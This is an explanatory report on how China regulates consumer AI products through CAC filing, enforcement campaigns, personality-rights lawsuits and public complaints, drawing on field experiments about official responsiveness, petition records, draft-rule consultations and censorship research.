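# How public backlash and courts shape AI deployment decisions inside China

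## How China decides which AI products reach the public

The state supervises Chinese companies that offer AI products to the public, such as chatbots, image generators and voice-cloning tools, from before launch for as long as the product exists. The main supervisor is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which leads regulation of online content and public-facing AI services. Online outrage, regulatory action and civil litigation can all put pressure on a company to change or withdraw a product. Online outrage is public criticism, mostly on social media, that is widespread enough for the company or officials to notice, though it has no legal force. Regulatory action, which includes CAC orders, is anything an agency does under its own powers, from holding up a launch to closing an app. Civil litigation is a lawsuit by a private person or company, which can end in a court order to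 stop, apologise or pay.

China has no single AI law. Its regulators have written separate rules for one application after another, an approach that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, calls "small-incision" legislation. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, on deepfakes and generative AI in 2023, on labels for AI-made content in 2025 and on human-like companions in July 2026. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) presents these rules as responses to concrete, existing social worries. Zhang Linghan is a law professor whom Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, lists among the notable voices in China's AI policy debate, so her account is partly an insider's. Sheehan, who traced the early rules to their origins, gives more weight to politics. He concludes that controlling information was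 the overriding goal and that other concerns, such as the treatment of delivery workers, were added as the drafts developed.

### From filing to launch

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the mainland public, regardless of what the underlying model can do. For example, a Shanghai start-up that builds an app to turn a photograph and a short voice recording into a talking character must follow the measures once it offers the app to the public. The measures do not apply to a company or university that develops and uses a model without offering it to the public.

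Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment and a filing. Filing means registering an algorithm or AI service with the regulator. The company has to finish the procedure before launch, so in practice filing works much like a licence, although the word suggests mere notification.

The start-up's next step depends on whose model it uses. If it trained its own, it must file the algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the generative AI service through the CAC's provincial office, a process Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. If the app only calls a model that another company has already filed, the start-up registers with the local office instead. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or features had completed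 registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). September and October added 133 filings and 224 registrations, so products built on another company's model are now the faster-growing group. Once the app is live, it must show the model's name and official number in a prominent place or on the product page.

According to Sheehan, developers filing with the algorithm registry, an online database, must explain how they train and deploy the algorithm, including which datasets they use, and submit a security self-assessment report. The public sees a limited version of the filing. In the registry's first years, some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, and CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technology that company staff resorted to metaphors to explain it. The agency has gained a lot of experience since then, but the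 number of completed filings is weak evidence of how thorough its checks are.

The start-up also needs approval from the app stores, private companies that do part of the regulator's work. Huawei's store added a special check of filings and AI labels in the first half of 2026, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a CAC notice republished by the state news agency Xinhua.

### Complaints, summonses and campaigns

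The CAC shares its powers over products already on the market with other agencies. Seven government bodies issued the generative AI measures together. According to Legal 500, China has no dedicated AI regulator, and each agency acts within its existing remit.

| Who | What they can do about a consumer AI product |
|---|---|
| CAC | Writes most AI rules, runs the filing system, leads national campaigns |
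| Provincial and city cyberspace offices | Handle filings and registrations, inspect local companies, summon managers, order corrections |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes the industry, helps write technical standards and ethics rules |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Acts against unfair competition and misleading claims, such as misuse of the DeepSeek name |
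| Ministry of Public Security | Pursues AI-enabled fraud and deepfake crime |
| Health and finance regulators | Supervise AI products in their own sectors |
| Platforms and app stores | Delete content, suspend accounts, refuse or remove apps |
| Courts | Order a company to stop, apologise or pay damages |

People might object if some users of the app start cloning the voices of well-known actors. The 2023 measures require the start-up to run an easy-to-use complaints portal, publish its time limits for responding and tell people the outcome. Users may also complain directly to the authorities. A complaint made only to the company can still reach a regulator, because a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter.

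A local cyberspace office usually takes the first official action, often by summoning the company's managers to a meeting where officials list the faults and demand corrections. In April 2026, China Daily reported, the CAC found that the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the character app Catbox and the image generator Jimeng had breached the Cybersecurity Law and the generative AI and labelling rules. Local offices summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems and issued warnings. Offices often summon several companies at once. MLex's *Shanghai summons six platforms in national online child-protection crackdown* (2026) describes one such case, which followed inspections of locally based gaming, video, social-networking, AI and other platforms. If a company refuses to make corrections, or the breach is serious, the authorities can suspend the service under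 the 2023 measures.

Regulators do much of this work through enforcement campaigns, which run for a limited time and target an announced set of abuses. A 2025 campaign dealt with more than 3,500 AI products between April and 20 June, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The first phase of the 2026 campaign, which began in April and targeted unfiled models, weak content filters and missing labels, had dealt with over 14,000 by early July. The second phase targeted content, including impersonation and harm to minors, and had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by September, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

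TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) puts the number of AI agents taken down in Shanghai alone at about 2,700 by mid-June 2025. If the local and national tallies count the same things, Shanghai accounted for roughly three quarters of the national total, and much of what the campaign removed was probably small bots hosted on larger platforms. The number of "products" removed is a poor measure of how often well-known apps had to change.

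Campaigns also collect complaints. For the 2026 campaign, the CAC opened a channel for public reports about AI, and Jiangsu province's office opened its own, which took tips on five kinds of violation. The published tallies do not separate cases that began with public reports from those that inspectors found themselves.

### What a lawsuit adds

An actor whose voice is cloned in an app can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. The National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) devotes a book to personality rights, which protect a person's name, portrait, voice, reputation and privacy. It defines a likeness as an external image by which others can identify someone. Article 1019 forbids anyone to make, use or publish that image without consent, subject to exceptions such as news reporting, and expressly bars falsifying it with information technology.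 Voices get much less coverage. A single sentence in Article 1023 extends the likeness rules to them, with any necessary adjustments. Claims over cloned voices rest on that sentence, and courts have used it to develop an identifiability test, which asks whether the relevant public can link the synthetic voice to a particular person.

The actor can ask for the use to stop and for an apology, and the usual time limits on lawsuits do not apply to either request. If she has evidence that delay would cause irreparable harm, she can ask the court under Article 997 to order the use to stop. Damages are harder to get. Legal 500 reports that in China's first case about an AI "hallucination", a false statement produced by a model, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service and applied fault liability. Under that rule, a claimant must normally show fault by the defendant as well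 as harm.

In 2017 and 2018, China created its three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, to hear online disputes, largely through online proceedings. They have issued several of the best-known rulings on AI. Their judgments do not bind other courts, but the Supreme People's Court and some lower courts publish selected decisions as non-binding "typical cases" to guide later rulings. The Supreme People's Court has included a voice-cloning decision among them. It also issues general guidance, most recently 24 provisions on AI disputes in September 2026 (the 2026 Opinions).

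All these courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. China's constitution protects trials from interference by administrative agencies and individuals, but Party committees for political and legal affairs coordinate the courts, the prosecutors and the police. A judge deciding whether a software company owes an actor money probably has considerable freedom, since neither outcome threatens the Party. But the choice of which judgments to publish as typical is partly a policy signal, so it is weak evidence of what courts would do if the law conflicted with official priorities.

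### How one channel sets off another

Officials who face no competitive elections still have reasons to listen to the public. Complaints reveal problems that subordinates would rather hide, and public anger can spread if officials ignore it. Authoritarian responsiveness is the extent to which such officials act on what citizens ask for. Where it is high, online outrage can hurt a company even if no customer leaves, because it may lead a regulator to intervene.

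In *State, Society, and Market*, Chen and Xu use case studies of the protection of minors and of content regulation to argue that the state, companies and society jointly produce China's AI norms. They object to explaining every rule by the Party's wish to stay in power. Their objection is fair, but the two explanations predict many of the same events, because a government that cared only about stability would also act on a complaint that millions of people share. The predictions differ for popular demands that officials find inconvenient and for complaints from small groups that cannot cause much trouble.

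Regulation can also influence public backlash and court cases. In July 2026 ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close the personalised AI agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, found that users on the social network Weibo objected to losing long-standing companions. Regulation probably helped to cause this outcry. It can also strengthen a lawsuit, since a company that skipped a labelling or complaint-handling duty will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. A judgment can then affect companies that had no part in the dispute, particularly once a court publishes it as a typical case.

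### Reading a company's retreat

When a company acts after a judgment, the reason is usually clear. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, summarises a case in which the court ordered two companies to apologise to a woman whose voice AI had reproduced, and awarded 250,000 yuan (roughly $35,000) in compensation. In another case in WIPO's collection, the maker of a face-swapping app had to apologise and pay 3,000 yuan. Action under a regulator's order is also publicly documented, at least when the regulator announces it. In June 2025, the regulator's Shanghai office announced that it had summoned the operator of the chat app Zhumengdao over suggestive content that harmed minors, Sixth Tone reports.

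It is harder to tell why companies withdraw AI products when they act before any public order. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, pulled its companion app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content. Tencent removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June 2026. Doubao scheduled the closure of its own companion feature for 15 July, the day new rules on human-like AI took effect, and told users only that it was a "product adjustment". An industry observer whom Ma and Zhang interviewed cited both compliance and weak commercial prospects.

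A company may pull back like this in response to users, a private call from a regulator, or a rule it expects. It may also be making an ordinary business decision that coincides with one of these. Each explanation should leave somewhat different evidence. If users are the cause, the change should follow a rise in complaints or cancellations, fix what users complained about, and happen even where no rule is pending. If a regulator called privately, several companies under the same local office should suddenly make similar changes, including companies that nobody had criticised. Staff interviews or leaked instructions could confirm the call. If the company is preparing for a rule, it will tend to act around when the draft is released or the rule takes effect, and to cut what the rule defines as a problem while keeping the same feature in its overseas versions.

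The closures of mid-2026 look more like preparation for a rule than a response to user pressure. Three large companies closed the feature within about two weeks of one another, close to a known legal deadline, and many of the users who spoke up wanted to keep it. Regulators may also have contacted the companies privately. Weak revenue might explain why the companies closed the feature when they could have adapted it.

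Better records would not always show whether public anger or official pressure made a company retreat, because each can act through the other. A company may give in to angry users because it expects officials to step in if the anger lasts. Separating the two causes would require knowing whether the company would have given in to the same users if officials plainly had not cared, which no archive records. An experiment can get closer by sending complaints about some randomly chosen targets and not others, then comparing what officials and companies do.

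## Field experiments on whether complaints change official and company behaviour

Researchers have run such experiments in China since at least 2012. They have written to officials posing as citizens seeking welfare payments or business advice, and have recruited volunteers to report factories that broke pollution limits. None of the experiments below involved an AI company, but the researchers randomly assigned the complaint each office or factory faced.

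### Asking county governments for help

Political scientists have three main explanations for why unelected officials answer citizens. Officials may fear that a grievance they ignore will grow into a protest. They may worry that their superiors, who decide on promotions, will hear that they ignored it. Or they may look after loyal Party members, whose support the leadership needs.

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested all three with variations on a single letter. In it, a fictitious man wrote that he and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill, and he was struggling to pay his son's school fees. His residential committee had told him that he did not qualify for Dibao, a cash benefit for households below a locally set income, and he asked the county government to help his family get it. The researchers posted the letter on the online forums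 that most counties run for citizens' questions. They found forums in 2,227 of China's 2,869 counties and managed to post on 2,103.

About a quarter of these counties received the plain letter. In the others, the man added a few words. In one version he wrote that people around him had the same problem and that, if the county could not help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". In another he wrote that he would have to report the matter to higher officials. In a third he presented himself as a long-standing Party member who had always followed its leadership. The team assigned the versions at random within each prefecture, the tier of government above the county, so that richer and poorer regions received a similar mix. It then looked for replies after 10 and 20 working days. For every 100 letters, the results were:

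| What the man added | Any reply | Reply that anyone could read | Reply with detailed guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 21 | 18 |
| Hint of collective action | 42 | 32 | 25 |
| Threat to tell superiors | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 36 | 25 | 18 |

Each threat brought 8 to 10 extra replies per 100 letters. The difference between the two threats could easily be due to chance, as could the difference between the loyal Party member's 36 replies and the plain letter's 32. Claiming loyalty therefore had no detectable effect on average, although it did bring more replies in counties with active forums. It may also be a weak test of favouritism, because a Party member with real connections would have little need to ask for welfare on a public website.

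County officials reacted to the hint of collective action, and were more likely to reply in public, although most people who commented on the design beforehand had thought the hint too mild to have any effect. The man did not mention a protest, and the word he used for "together" has no political overtones in Chinese. Chen and colleagues suggest that giving one public answer is easier than finding and contacting everyone who shares the grievance. A threat to tell superiors had a smaller effect on public replies, which is statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between counties. Officials who receive such a threat may prefer to settle the matter quietly.

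The threats in the first two rows, one from below and one from above, overlap. A protest is bad for a county official partly because his superiors will hear about it. He may also dislike protests because they take up his time and can scare off investors. The experiment cannot show which motive was at work, and Chen and colleagues accept that the motives may reinforce one another.

A reply also doesn't show that the county would have paid the benefit, and nobody could check because the family did not exist. Both threats made detailed guidance more common, which takes more effort to write than a request for the man's address, but the threat to tell superiors also made brush-offs more common. *Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025), a study of online petitions between 2022 and 2024, concludes that local officials under heavy pressure from above often deal with citizens' demands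 only for show.

### Whether the county results hold up

Jinwen Wu, a predoctoral fellow at Stanford, has re-run the main analyses under Xu's supervision. She used the original data, so she could check the calculations but not whether officials would react the same way again.

New data support the baseline reply rate of 32% for the plain welfare letter, even though they come from a quite different request. In *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States*, Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu (2023) asked roughly 2,000 local governments in each country how to start a business. The Chinese governments were mostly counties, the tier that Chen and colleagues had contacted. In 2017 and 2018, 36% of the Chinese governments replied, compared with 37% in Germany and 22% in the United States.

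Köhler and colleagues varied other details related to pressure from above, though they did not repeat the threats. Chinese offices were 9% more likely to answer someone who wanted to make construction materials than someone who wanted to recycle waste, which fits a system that rewards officials for growth. The difference was not significant in Germany or the United States. Mayors for the next term are chosen around the time of the national congress, and Chinese offices were 4% more likely to reply before the congress than after it. Both effects are small, and the second gives only modest support to the idea that officials answer citizens to win promotion.

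Older experiments suggest a fourth reason for officials to reply. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, sent 1,225 requests to the "Mayor's Mailbox" of prefecture-level governments in 2012 and 2013 and received helpful answers to 43%. The requests came from invented citizens who asked harmless questions, such as ones about the minimum wage, and had no obvious way to cause trouble. Distelhorst and Hou argue that officials answer such people to keep the letters coming. If citizens gave up on the mailbox, the government would lose an easy source of information about failing services and local anger.

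They also found more helpful answers in places with more recorded strikes and a smaller share of the economy in farming. After controlling for these factors, they found that richer local governments did no better. Strikes were not randomly assigned, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the comparisons between letters. It fits their theory, but fear of unrest could also explain it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How institutionalized feedback works*, also dispute the view that authoritarian governments respond mainly to threats of instability.

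Officials' responses can depend a good deal on who is complaining, so a system that is responsive on average can still ignore particular groups. In an earlier experiment, Distelhorst and Hou's *Ingroup Bias in Official Behavior*, local officials were 33% less likely to help people with ethnic Muslim names than people whose names carried no ethnic marker.

All these letters date from 2018 or before. CEIAS's *Responsive Authoritarianism in China* (2019), a review of the research, found signs that responsiveness was declining as Xi Jinping centralised power. The 36% reply rate shows no such decline at county level up to 2018, though it measures replies to a would-be investor, whom most local officials would want to please.

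### Reporting factories that broke pollution limits

The welfare-letter research measured only how officials replied. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) also measured how complaints affected companies, which makes its experiment the closest parallel to public pressure on an AI developer.

China requires its largest industrial polluters to install meters that record emissions every hour. Local environmental bureaus receive the readings, and provincial websites publish them next to the legal limits. When the study began, the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Regulators could therefore see violations, yet more than a third of the plants broke a limit at some point in 2019. A bureau has to inspect a plant before punishing it, and for heavy penalties it must first give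 a warning and a month to improve, which leaves bureaus a lot of room to ignore violations.

From May to December 2020, Buntaine and colleagues checked the readings daily. Graduate students who did not know which group a plant was in weeded out false alarms, such as meters still running after production had stopped. What happened next depended on the plant's group:

- For one seventh of the plants, the team did nothing.
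- For five sevenths, a volunteer complained privately. Depending on the plant, this meant a direct message to the bureau on Weibo, a report on the official complaints website, a call to the government hotline, a call to the company, or both calls.
- For the remaining seventh, a volunteer described the violation in a public Weibo post and tagged the local bureau.

The volunteers used much the same wording throughout and filed 2,941 complaints. Plants in the group that nobody complained about broke a limit on about 9.4 of every 1,000 days. Private complaints cut that to about 7.1 days, a fall of about a quarter, and public posts cut it to about 3.6, a fall of more than 60%. These averages include plants that never broke a limit during the experiment and so never received a complaint. Almost all the improvement came from plants that had broken limits in the weeks before the experiment began.

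Public posts also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' waste gas by 12.2%. They reduced chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, by 3.7%, though the evidence for this is weaker. Private complaints had no clear effect on either. The researchers found no sign that plants had tampered with their meters.

When the team accompanied inspectors, it found that nearly all the large polluters already owned the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save energy. After public complaints, more plants dropped to less than 40% of the limit rather than staying just under it, as one would expect if they had turned the equipment back on.

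### What made the public posts work

In a second experiment within the public group, Buntaine and colleagues paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. The other posts averaged fewer than one. The extra attention raised the share of posts that a bureau answered from about 16% to 22% and roughly doubled the average length of the response. The share with a documented inspection rose from about 7% to between 11% and 12%.

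These gains are imprecise because they were estimated from 662 posts. The true increase in replies could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. But all three measures moved in the same direction, and plants whose first violation was the subject of a promoted post were less likely to offend again.

Officials the team interviewed said that local politicians wanted them to go easy on important employers, but that a protest over pollution could end a career. A visible complaint makes that risk more pressing. Consistent with this account, bureau chiefs in the last three years of a five-year term, when promotion is nearer, reacted more strongly to public posts than those who had recently started.

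Concern for a company's image seems to have mattered less. Makers of finished goods, who might worry more about their reputation with consumers, did not respond more than other plants. A private call to the company worked about as well as a private complaint to the government, so companies did take some notice of complainants. The much larger effect of public posts probably came mostly through the regulator, but the team could not trace every step because it could not observe inspections in the private groups.

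In half of the private Weibo messages, volunteers warned the bureau that they would go to a higher level of government if it did not solve the problem. The warning made no measurable difference to the bureau's efforts, whereas a similar threat in the welfare experiment brought 8 more replies per 100 from county governments. A threat to contact newspapers did not help either, though some of those estimates are rough.

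Buntaine and colleagues point out that higher officials can already see every complaint on the official platform. This explanation is incomplete, because the volunteers made this threat in private Weibo messages, outside that platform. But the emissions readings were already online, where the ministry could see them, so a bureau could not hide them. A county official could still hope that nobody above him would hear of one family's rejected application. If that is the reason for the difference, going over an official's head works best when his superiors do not yet know about the problem.

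On average, the experiment did not find that complaints about some factories led others to pollute more, as might happen if an office with few inspectors moved them to the factories people complained about. The researchers assigned 95% of plants to receive complaints in some prefectures and 70% in others. If inspectors were simply moving between factories, plants in the no-complaint group should have polluted more in the 95% prefectures, but on average they did not. The margin of error is wide, at around 4 violations per 1,000 plant-days either way, so the experiment could have missed some displacement.

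Sulphur dioxide levels in the surrounding air were about 3.5% lower in the prefectures with more complaints, according to monitoring stations independent of the factories' own meters. That estimate is also noisy, but it is more encouraging because it suggests that complaints had some effect overall.

### How far the results carry over to AI

*Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022), a plain-language summary, limits its claim about the power of social media to "certain domains". Pollution was a favourable domain because the state had set a numerical limit and published the reading, so the volunteers never had to argue about whether a plant had broken the law. A particular local office also had a duty to investigate, and the plant could usually comply by flipping a switch. Only some of AI companies' duties resemble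 the pollution rules in these ways.

| Duty | How clear is the rule? | Can outsiders see a breach? | How hard is it to fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep emissions below the limit | Numerical limit | Yes, from hourly readings | Usually easy |
| Show the model's name and official number | Clear | Yes, on the app or its product page | Easy |
| Label AI-made content | Fairly clear | Often, if viewers can tell that AI made it | Fairly easy for the app that makes it |
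| Get consent to copy a face or voice | Clear in principle, but identification takes judgment | The person copied often can | Removal is easy, prevention is harder |
| Keep the underlying model safe | Few simple thresholds | Rarely | Can require retraining or withdrawal |

The duty to display a model's official number is probably the closest match. Anyone can open the app, look for the number and send a screenshot to the local cyberspace office. Labels are nearly as good, because a missing label is visible on the screen and local offices already act on such breaches, as they did in the Jianying case. But viewers are least likely to report the most convincing fakes. There is no equivalent of the hourly meter unless platforms can reliably detect AI-made content automatically.

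Disputes over consent to use a likeness only partly resemble the cases in the field experiments. An actor who hears her cloned voice in an advertisement knows at once that something is wrong, and her fans may recognise the voice too. But fans cannot see whether she signed a contract, and the company can dispute that the voice is hers. A regulator therefore has to gather evidence and make a judgment, which gives it more reason to leave the matter to a court. Public pressure should work best where the copy is unmistakable and the person has publicly denied giving permission.

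Public complaints are poorly suited to improving model safety. A user can post a screenshot of one harmful answer, and the company can block that answer within hours. But the screenshot does not show how often the model fails, or whether it would give the same help if the request were phrased differently. Experts can test for that, but the public sees little of what developers file with the regulator. If nobody has yet misused a dangerous ability, there are also no victims to complain. Someone who knows how to get dangerous advice out of a chatbot may hesitate to publish the evidence, since others could use the method to cause harm.

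The parallel with pollution is weaker for every AI duty because an app's users are geographically scattered. People who live near a polluting plant breathe the same air and can gather outside the same government building, so the local bureau has good reason to fear them. The users of a Shanghai company's app live all over China and are unlikely to turn up at the Shanghai cyberspace office, which also has a successful local company to protect. But a national outcry is more likely to attract the central CAC's attention, and pressure from above could then have the same effect as fear of a local protest did in the pollution study.

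The effect of a much larger outcry is also unknown. Ten extra likes made a difference to a bureau used to seeing almost none. Ten million views might have a much larger effect, but they would also give officials a reason to suppress the discussion instead of dealing with its cause. Chen and colleagues cite research by King, Pan and Roberts, who found that Chinese censors mainly remove posts about real-world collective action and tolerate much ordinary criticism. Anger at an AI app should usually be tolerated, as long as nobody tries to organise a gathering.

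The volunteers and the invented jobless man all asked officials to apply an existing policy. People who are upset about a new AI product often want a rule that doesn't exist yet, or want a company to stop doing something legal. The experiments offer no direct evidence on whether such demands work.

For existing rules, the pollution study suggests that public complaints should lead to faster corrections than private ones. Volunteers could test this by finding apps with missing labels or official numbers, then reporting some publicly on Weibo and others through the CAC's private channel. The trial would take little effort, since the pollution volunteers needed less than five minutes for each complaint. It would also show whether companies fix the problem before the regulator replies, which the pollution study could not establish.

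## Petition records, public consultations and social media data

Researchers wrote the complaints in the field experiments, but Chinese citizens also send officials hundreds of thousands of messages, comment on draft rules and argue on social media. These records cover a much wider range of demands than the experiments, including demands for new rules. They are weaker evidence of cause and effect because nobody assigned the complaints at random, and because officials and platforms decide which ones the public can see.

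### Complaints on official message boards

The Local Leader Message Board is a national website where people can write to the officials who run their area. Wang and colleagues downloaded 238,835 messages sent to the Party secretaries of prefecture-level cities in 2020 and 2021 to see whether officials treat complaints better than other messages. Users must label each message as a question, thanks, a suggestion, a request for help or a complaint. About 37% of the messages were labeled as complaints.

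Officials answered nearly 98% of all messages, so the team studied what the answers contained. About 71% were what the team called concrete replies, which gave specific information or described an action. Only 15% indicated that the problem had gone away. Complaints were more likely to receive each of these kinds of answer. After allowing for differences between cities, topics and Party secretaries, the odds of a concrete reply were about 40% higher for a complaint, which would raise a 70% chance to roughly 77%.

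Wang and colleagues argue that fear of unrest cannot fully explain this advantage, because people who want to threaten officials tend to use Weibo or other unofficial sites. They also searched the messages for 51 words associated with protest. Messages containing one received slightly more concrete replies, but complaints kept nearly all their advantage after the team accounted for this. The word list is a crude measure because it flagged 41% of all messages, surely far more than hinted at a protest.

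The team proposed that officials value bad news because they hear too little of it, and that they fear punishment for mishandling a complaint. Its measures of these two motives explained at most a tenth of complaints' advantage. The records are therefore much stronger evidence that officials favour complaints than of why they do.

The team also collected 793,119 messages from Wuhan's own message board and tested its theory on the 157,221 from 2019, before the pandemic. Wuhan's board had no complaint label, so the researchers identified complaints by their wording. Complaints again received more concrete replies, though the advantage was smaller. They were no more likely than other messages to get the problem solved. Wang and colleagues suggest that Wuhan's offices lacked the money or authority to fix harder problems, and that officials take the national board more seriously because the central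 authorities run it.

### Closed cases and solved problems

Hu and colleagues studied the offices that write such replies. They analysed 861 petitions from the website of a district of about 1.1 million people and interviewed 28 petition officials and 22 petitioners. They also read internal documents on how the district assesses its staff.

The district reported that it completed 91% of cases a year, yet officials solved only 32.4% of environmental complaints, the most common kind. A petition official explained that "completion" usually means telling people the outcome. He said his office solves a problem if the demand has a clear basis in law or policy. If the demand has no such basis, or there is no money, the office still replies, but "perfunctorily". In one case, residents asked the government to dismantle chemical plants whose toxic gases were harming their health. The government replied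 that a rural housing project was on hold and encouraged villagers to renovate their homes.

These replies make sense given how the district judges its staff. Officials must answer petitions from its phone app within seven days or face discipline, but the petition office cannot order other departments to act. Its staff can always reply on time, whether or not anyone fixes the problem. Staff who try harder can even get into trouble. One employee helped settle a dispute over unpaid wages, and her superiors reprimanded her after one of the workers complained about her attitude. She concluded that staff should be "cold and neutral".

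The two studies mostly measure different things. Wang and colleagues compared complaints with other messages, while Hu and colleagues compared replies with solutions. Officials can give complaints priority and still leave most unsolved. The national board shows the same large gap between the share of messages answered and the share solved. Both teams think officials do much of this work because they fear punishment from above.

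The two studies disagree about what a detailed reply is worth. Wang and colleagues expect few false promises, because citizens can complain again and lying in writing to the central authorities is risky. The officials Hu and colleagues interviewed did not need to lie, because their superiors accepted honest replies that solved nothing. The district's figures may also make it look better than it is, because it publishes only non-sensitive cases and leaves out nearly all disputes over demolition and relocation.

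If other offices work like this district's, a report of a missing AI label should get results, while a request to keep chatbots out of schools is more likely to get a polite acknowledgement. A cyberspace office that announces it has "handled" thousands of public reports about AI may only have closed the cases without solving them.

### Whose comments change draft rules

Since 2019, the CAC has opened drafts of almost all its new rules to public comment, usually for a single round. Anyone can comment by email or letter, and for formal regulations they can also use the Ministry of Justice's website. The CAC does not publish the comments, so outsiders cannot trace a change to the person or company that asked for it.

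Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China’s Cyber Governance*, compared the public drafts and final versions of 25 documents that the CAC drafted between 2014 and 2023 to measure how much the texts changed. One of his measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that appear in both versions divided by the number that appear in either, so identical texts score 1. If a draft read "providers must guarantee accuracy" and the final rule read "providers must improve accuracy", the two versions would share three of five distinct words and score 0.6.

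Brussee then tested four things that might lead to bigger changes:

| Possible reason for a bigger change | What he found |
|---|---|
| The CAC has no strong view of its own | Clear difference: the median score was 0.53 where its preferences were weak and 0.78 where they were strong |
| More agencies issue the rule together | Some sign of an effect (correlation with similarity of −0.25) |
| The public is divided or angry about the topic | No clear difference overall |
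| The technology or type of rule is new | No clear difference |

With only 25 documents, a correlation of −0.25 could easily be due to chance. Brussee's other similarity measure gives −0.38, and the link becomes much stronger if he excludes one set of cybersecurity rules, which 13 agencies issued and which barely changed. He suspects nobody could bargain over those rules because they were too closely tied to national security.

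The result on public anger is also tentative, because he had to judge for himself which topics were contentious. Among those topics, drafts on personal data changed a lot, while drafts on online content changed little. People angry about personal data mostly blame companies, whereas people angry about deleted posts often blame the state. Public anger may therefore influence drafts more when it is not directed at the state.

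The generative AI measures were the second most heavily rewritten document in the set. The April 2023 draft held providers legally responsible for everything their models produced and covered uses that the public would never see. The draft alarmed businesses, and Chinese experts published critical articles and submitted them to the CAC. The final version came out 64 days after the comment period closed. It exempted research and internal uses, and it required providers to take sufficient measures against banned content, whereas the draft had required them to prevent it entirely.

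Brussee thinks these objections succeeded because they appealed to something the leadership already wanted. If strict rules made China fall behind the United States in AI, they could harm national security too. Seven agencies signed the final text, so the CAC also had to satisfy other ministries. He cannot rule out that private meetings did more than the public comments, and his measure shows how much a text changed but not who changed it.

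In this case, consultation made an AI rule looser, apparently under the influence of companies and experts. Brussee found no comparable case in which comments from ordinary users made an AI rule stricter. His data end in 2023, before the consultation on the companion rules.

### Which anger stays online

Officials can ignore a petition or a consultation comment without anyone else noticing, whereas a social media post can reach millions of people if censors leave it up. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) is a study of what censors remove, based on posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Software saved the posts before censors could reach them and later checked which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei to a popular video game.

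The researchers focused on sudden bursts of discussion. In three cases involving protest or the risk of it, including Ai's arrest, censors removed about 80% of the posts that took a side, whether they attacked the state or defended it. For three sensitive subjects without that risk, such as corruption policy and rising food prices, censors removed about 10%, again regardless of side. King and colleagues concluded that the censors' main aim was to stop people from acting together. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they removed at a high rate all the time.

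Censors applied the same logic to anger at companies. In January 2011, villagers in Jiangsu gathered at a battery factory because lead pollution had made children ill, and censors removed a large share of the posts about it. They also removed posts on a local website supporting an environmental campaigner, probably because he had a record of organising people, even though the central government backed him.

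*Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) found that many of the critical posts in the 2013 sample coincided with official consultations in which the state had asked for criticism. Censors' tolerance of those posts is therefore weaker evidence of how they treat uninvited criticism. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship directives, Gueorguiev and Malesky accepted only a more cautious version of the 2013 conclusion.

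Censorship also depends on the type of criticism. In a survey experiment, *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao 2018) asked roughly 60 media professionals which content they would censor. They tended to allow criticism of poor public services and block challenges to the Party's leading role. They were far more likely to block texts that combined the two. A post complaining that a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice is therefore less likely to be censored than one that also blames the Party for allowing it.

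Platforms delete posts and also report some users to the government. Gallagher and Miller found in *Who not what* (2021) that these reports often depend less on what a post says than on who wrote it. A famous actor who denounces a copy of her voice can draw far more attention to the problem than an unknown user can, but she may also draw more attention from the authorities.

Platforms do most of the removal themselves. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025) describes how harsh and arbitrary punishments push private companies to tighten their own controls. These companies have reason to remove too much, because deleting a harmless complaint annoys one user, while leaving up a forbidden post risks a penalty.

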